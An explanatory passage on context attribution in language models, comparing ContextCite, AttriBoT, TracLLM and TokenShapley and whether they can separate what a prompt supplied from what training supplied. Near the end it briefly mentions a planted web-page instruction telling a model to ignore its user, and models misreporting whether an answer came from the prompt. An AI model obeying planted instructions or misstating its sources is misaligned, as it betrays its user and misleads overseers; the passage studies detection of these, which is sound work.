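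A single unusual demonstration can also be a mistake. In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026), models had to infer a rule, such as addition, from a set of demonstrations that included a corrupted one. Decoding the models' provisional predictions layer by layer showed strong confidence in both the correct and corrupted rules in the late layers. The paper suggests that models represent both rules and sometimes fail to select the right one. A high attribution score is therefore ambiguous, since the demonstration that receives it may either clarify the rule or have the wrong label.

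Written reasoning creates a further difficulty, which affects many current models because they work through a problem before answering. Ye and colleagues tried this with an instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-27B on Add-or-Multiply, scoring the demonstrations for their effect on the final answer:

| Method | Top-1 | Top-2 | Share of the score that went to the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 10% | 20% | |
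| Erasure | 11.3% | 17.4% | 82.1% |
| Gradient norm | 12.4% | 37.6% | 35.4% |
| Input times gradient | 14.9% | 29.8% | 23.0% |
| Integrated gradients | 8.9% | 22.7% | 42.9% |

When the model reasoned before answering, every method did worse than without reasoning, and erasure did no better than guessing. This makes sense, because once the reasoning contains the rule, the model can finish the answer without using the demonstrations again. Erasing the disambiguating demonstration at that point doesn't remove its effect on the reasoning. To measure the full effect, we would have to delete the demonstration and have the model reason again, preferably several times, because the reasoning can vary between runs of the same prompt.

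## Can attribution separate what the prompt supplied from what training supplied?

Suppose a user pastes an article about the Moon into a prompt and asks for the Moon's diameter. One sentence of the article gives it as 3,475 kilometres, and the model answers with that figure. A capable model also learned this figure in training, so if we delete the sentence and ask again, the answer stays the same and its probability barely changes. The sentence therefore gets a leave-one-out score near zero, as does an irrelevant sentence about moon dust.

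A disambiguating example can also score zero if the model would have applied the right rule without it. In that case, the model relies on in-weight knowledge, which it stored in its parameters during training.

The three-case example shows how much the score depends on the weights. Suppose that a model fits least squares to its training cases and its prompt together, that it trained on A, B and C, and that the prompt repeats one of them. These are the drops in the prediction for the query (2, 1):

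| Case in the prompt | Removing it from the prompt | Removing it from the prompt, if training had left it out | Removing it from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.2 | 1 | 1.2 |

B is irrelevant to this query, while C is largely redundant. The same line of the prompt scores 1 if training did not include C and 0.2 if it did. With ten copies of C in training, removing the line would lower the prediction by only 0.006, but removing every copy would lower it by more than 1.4.

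### Supporting an answer and contributing to it

*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two relations between a source and an answer. A source corroborates an answer if it supports the answer, for instance because the answer follows logically from it. A source contributes to an answer if the model would have responded differently without it. Corroboration doesn't depend on the model, so if two models give the same answer, the same sources corroborate it, even if one model reached it by chance.

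They define contribution only for training sources, by comparing the model with one trained without the source. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to prompts and named the task context attribution. The sentence about the Moon's diameter supports the answer but may not have contributed to it. Conversely, if a model mistakes the Moon's radius for its diameter, the sentence with the radius contributed to the wrong answer without supporting it.

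If attribution confuses the two, a user can lose the evidence for a correct answer. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) gives the example of a passage correctly stating that a certain command works in version 1 of pandas, a data-analysis library. If the model already learned this in training, the passage may get a low score, and a system that keeps only high-scoring passages would discard it.

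Cheng, Geuter and colleagues (2026), in *Jevidence*, measured how often removal misses supporting evidence. They tested classifiers built from language models, which choose among given options without writing text, on 3,279 questions for which people had marked the evidence. They compared leave-one-out scores with a probe, a linear formula trained to predict those scores from the model's attention. On questions where deleting a single marked passage lowered the probability of the model's answer by at least 0.05, the probe ranked a marked passage first only 1 to 5 percentage points more often than leave-one-out did. On the other questions, where the document repeated the evidence or the model didn't need it, the probe did so 20 to 42 points more often.

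A probe trained on leave-one-out scores can outperform those scores, presumably because it learned what attention to useful evidence looks like from the questions where removal worked, and recognised the same pattern where removal failed. But the probe also found the marked evidence fairly reliably when the classifier's answer was wrong. This helps someone check the answer, but it doesn't show what the answer depended on.

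### Four ways to score a passage

ContextCite repeatedly removes a random half of the sentences, on average, and computes how probable the original response still is. It then fits a linear model to the log-odds of the response, with one coefficient per sentence, much like LIME with equal weighting. A penalty sets most coefficients to zero, because a response usually depends on only a few sentences. As a result, the method needs few runs, and in one example 32 were enough for 98 sentences. If two sentences both give the answer, some of the random prompts lack both, so ContextCite can still give them credit. If ten sentences give it, almost none of the random prompts lack all ten. Removing sentences also never removes what is stored in the model's weights, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge. They also note that if a model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old.", the age may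 get no source, because it follows from the model's own previous sentence.

AttriBoT computes leave-one-out scores directly:

> score of passage i = log p(response | full prompt) − log p(response | prompt without passage i)

*AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) mainly offers ways to do this faster. The program reuses its calculations for the text before the deleted passage. It can also delete whole paragraphs first, then examine sentences only in the paragraphs that mattered, or use a smaller model from the same family in place of the large one. Together these shortcuts can make the method over 300 times faster. On questions that require several Wikipedia paragraphs, the scores of an 8-billion-parameter model correlated at 0.94 with those of a 70-billion-parameter one, and a 1-billion-parameter model's scores correlated at 0.88. But smaller models generally know fewer facts, so their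 scores are probably least accurate where the large model could have answered without the passage.

TracLLM searches a long prompt by splitting it in half, scoring the halves, keeping the best pieces and splitting those again until it reaches single passages. It gives each piece the higher of two scores. One is the leave-one-out score, doubled. The other measures how much the piece raises the probability of the response when it is the only context:

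> score alone = log p(response | this piece only) − log p(response | no context)

Comparing the response's probability given only one passage with its probability given no context can find a passage whose information appears elsewhere in the prompt, since neither run includes the duplicate. This doesn't help when the model learned the same information in training, because the response is then probable even with no context.

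TokenShapley, at least as Trinh and colleagues describe it, scores context passages without removing any text. For each token in the response, it finds the context tokens whose internal representations in the model are most similar. It treats these as the neighbours in a nearest-neighbour model and divides the credit among them with Shapley values. A passage's score is the sum of its tokens' positive values.

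Newer work further reduces the compute needed for removal scores. Liaw and colleagues prove that, if the output responds smoothly enough to gradually fading out parts of the prompt, one can estimate every leave-one-out score with a number of model runs that doesn't grow with the length of the prompt. Their algorithm comes with an error guarantee, which the older shortcuts lack. A score near zero is still ambiguous, though, because the exact score is just as ambiguous.

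### Putting known facts into the weights

Outsiders rarely know what data a language model was pretrained on, so Trinh and colleagues controlled part of the knowledge of three open models by fine-tuning them on a collection of cybersecurity texts. They kept a second collection out of the training. For each of 1,987 multiple-choice questions, they assembled a document from three passages in the training collection and three in the held-out one. GPT-4o selected the most relevant passages and joined them into a continuous text. They instructed it to keep every fact and mark which passage each part came from.

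The models did learn from the fine-tuning. Without any passages, Llama 3 8B's accuracy rose from 42.2% to 76.6%, and Qwen3 8B's rose from 53.8% to 96.8%.

The first test asked whether each attribution method ranked the six passages in the same order before and after fine-tuning. The measure of agreement, rank-biased overlap, is 1 for identical rankings and gives most weight to the top places:

| Method | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 32B |
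|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| TokenShapley | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| AttriBoT | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| TracLLM | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.37 |

Two random orderings of six passages would average about 0.32 with the settings used here, so the rankings were even less similar than these numbers suggest. On the two smaller models, the rankings that AttriBoT and TracLLM gave before fine-tuning barely predicted the rankings they gave afterwards. Scores from ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM also shifted downwards, as one would expect if the models relied less on the passages. TokenShapley's scores changed only slightly.

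The second test measured whether the scores could show where each passage came from. None of the methods labels a passage's source, so Trinh and colleagues added a rule to do so. For AttriBoT and TokenShapley, a passage with at least an equal share of the total positive score (one sixth, with six passages) counts as in-context information, and any other passage counts as something the model already knew. The rule for ContextCite and TracLLM is similar but also accounts for how well the model can answer with no context. Since half the passages came from each collection, random labels would be right 50% of the time. The best result was 52%, for TokenShapley on Llama 3 8B.

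Trinh and colleagues conclude that existing attribution methods can't separate what the prompt supplied from what the model learned in training, and that these methods give unfaithful scores when the two overlap.

### Did the methods fail, or did the question?

The changed rankings are weak evidence that an attribution method is unfaithful. Trinh and colleagues assume that a passage that contributes to an answer still contributes after the model has learned the same fact, so a faithful method should rank it the same. The passage does still support the answer, but it makes less difference to the prediction. Once a model has learned case C, removing a line with C from its prompt changes the prediction less than before, so a faithful removal score should drop from 1 to 0.2.

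Some of the disagreement may also be noise. Trinh and colleagues measured how sufficient a method's top passages were on their own and how necessary they were to the base model. On Qwen3 32B, TracLLM's top three passages alone provided the whole benefit of the full document, yet removing them eliminated only 44% of that benefit. The other three passages must have contained much of the same information. Interchangeable passages may swap ranks for trivial reasons. Repeating the comparison after fine-tuning on unrelated text would show how much of the change came from the new knowledge.

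A more serious problem with the source test is that its labels record which collection a passage came from, not which copy of the information the model used. The test keeps only the questions that the fine-tuned model answers correctly without any passages and the base model answers incorrectly. The fine-tuned model therefore needed none of the six passages, including the three labelled as in-context information.

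For such a question, AttriBoT should give no passage a positive score if removing any one passage leaves the response as probable as before. The rule then labels all six passages as already known. Three of those labels are right, so a method that correctly found that no passage mattered would score exactly 50%. If only one passage gets a positive score, the rule labels only that one as in-context information, which gives four correct labels out of six if the passage came from the held-out collection and two if it didn't. The rules also ignore the absolute size of the scores, so when all six are tiny, the labels may depend mostly on noise.

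Even a held-out passage may contain facts the model has already learned. GPT-4o chose both kinds of passage for their relevance to the same question and answer, so they may well state the same facts. The models could also have learned some of them in pretraining.

Trinh and colleagues tried every possible threshold on the two smaller models, and the results stayed close to chance, so a poorly chosen threshold can't explain the failure. They blame the methods' reliance on removing text, but that can't be the only problem, because TokenShapley compares internal representations instead and did no better in practice.

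So the experiment shows that a low score shouldn't be taken to mean that the model already knew the information, or a high score to mean that the information was new to it. It doesn't show that the methods measure the prompt's own influence badly. In the same paper, ContextCite predicted how removing random parts of the prompt would affect Llama 3 8B's output, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97 on three ordinary datasets. ContextCite can also find a planted instruction, such as a line in a web page that tells the model to ignore its user. Cohen-Wang and colleagues report that it ranked such text first more than 95% of the time. The prompt is the only source of a planted instruction, so removing the text gives a clear result.

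When either the prompt or training alone would have been enough to produce the answer, asking which one the model used may not make sense. The model could draw on both at once, and removing either one would leave the answer unchanged.

### Reading the source from the model

One could also train a classifier to predict whether an answer came from the prompt or the weights, instead of converting removal scores into labels. According to Trinh and colleagues, *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (Brink, Boer and Ulmer, 2026) does this with a lightweight classifier. Any such classifier needs training examples with known sources, which are easy to produce when only the prompt or only the weights contain the answer. Someone would still have to show that a classifier trained on these examples gives meaningful results when both contain it.

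The fine-tuning that Zhou and colleagues used to improve models' self-reports is another way to do this. They corrected the last line of each training response to match the result of their removal test. The line names a suggestion, retrieved passage or other outside information only if the answer depended on it, and otherwise reads "none". Fine-tuning raised the average success rates of four open models from 49–80% to 85–90%, where guessing gives 50%.

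A much simpler rule, crediting the suggestion whenever the answer matches it, does nearly as well on that measure. It scores 76% to 89% because a model rarely gives a particular wrong answer unless somebody has suggested it. The harder cases are those where the model agrees with the suggestion but might have given the same answer anyway, as with the Moon's diameter. The simple rule can only reach 50% on these cases. Training raised Qwen3-8B from 49% to 77% on them, and Qwen3-14B from 68% to 82%.

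The removal labels account for most of this gain. When Zhou and colleagues shuffled the labels between examples, Qwen3-8B learned the format of the last line but stayed at 50% overall. An untrained model told to name only information that changed its answer scored 51%. A model trained to acknowledge a suggestion in its reasoning scored 74% there, but 50% in the final answer that users see.

The method also worked on longer passages that a language model had written to argue for wrong answers to science questions, raising the success rate from 66% to between 77% and 84% in three training runs. But when two pieces of information in the prompt conflicted and the one that mattered was another AI's answer, the trained Qwen models named it only 8% or 9% of the time.

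Most of the remaining mistakes involve confusing what the prompt supplied with what the model learned in training. Zhou and colleagues examined 50 cases in which the model credited information that hadn't mattered, and in 48 of them it would have given the same answer anyway. They also examined 50 cases of the opposite mistake. In 32 of those, the answer depended on the prompt, but the model presented it as its own knowledge. Both mistakes were more common when the model was unsure of the answer.

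A model trained on removal labels also inherits their main limitation. "None" means that removing the information wouldn't have changed the answer, but Zhou and colleagues say the model may still have relied on it internally. A sentence with the Moon's diameter and a sentence about moon dust would both get "none". A user can learn from the label whether the answer would have been the same without the document, but not whether the document supports the answer.

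### Removing the prompt and the knowledge

To tell a redundant passage from an irrelevant one, we have to measure the effect of the passage both when the model knows its contents and when it doesn't. Writing f for the output, for example the probability of the answer, we need four values:

> effect if known = f(passage and knowledge) − f(knowledge only)
>
> effect if not known = f(passage only) − f(neither)
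>
> redundancy = effect if not known − effect if known

For the line with case C, the two effects are 0.2 and 1, so the redundancy is 0.8. For B, both effects and the redundancy are 0. A passage with a small first effect and a large second one duplicates something the model learned in training, while an irrelevant passage has no effect in either condition.

Trinh and colleagues already have a fine-tuned model and a base model that lacks what fine-tuning added, so they could test how much the prompt repeats what training supplied. They ran the attribution methods on both models but compared mainly the rankings and the overall distribution of the scores. Comparing the size of each passage's score on the two models, for one fixed response, would come closer to measuring this redundancy. The comparison would work best if the base model had no other source for the facts. The simplest way to ensure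 that is to invent the facts, as Yu and colleagues did to trace facts to training documents. Researchers could then put each fact into the prompt, the weights, both or neither.

Facts learned in pretraining are much harder to remove. Estimates of which training texts matter are still unreliable for large language models, and deleting the obvious texts may not be enough, as Sindlinger and colleagues found with well-documented facts. Removal also has a limit, because training gives a model its ability to read a passage as well as its facts. Training also influences how readily the model uses its prompt. *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge* (Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines this influence. A model without any training couldn't use the article about the Moon at all, so we can divide credit between the prompt and training for a particular fact, but not for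 the whole answer.

Someone with an ordinary model and no way to retrain it can still learn something from a few extra runs. Cheng and colleagues sorted their questions by running the model with all the marked evidence deleted, with only that evidence kept, and with the whole document deleted. If the answer changes without the document but stays the same without the marked passages, other parts of the document probably contain the same information. If the answer stays the same without the document, the model can produce it from the question and its weights alone. In that case, a low removal score is no reason to discard a passage, and anyone who needs a source for the answer should check directly whether the passage supports it.
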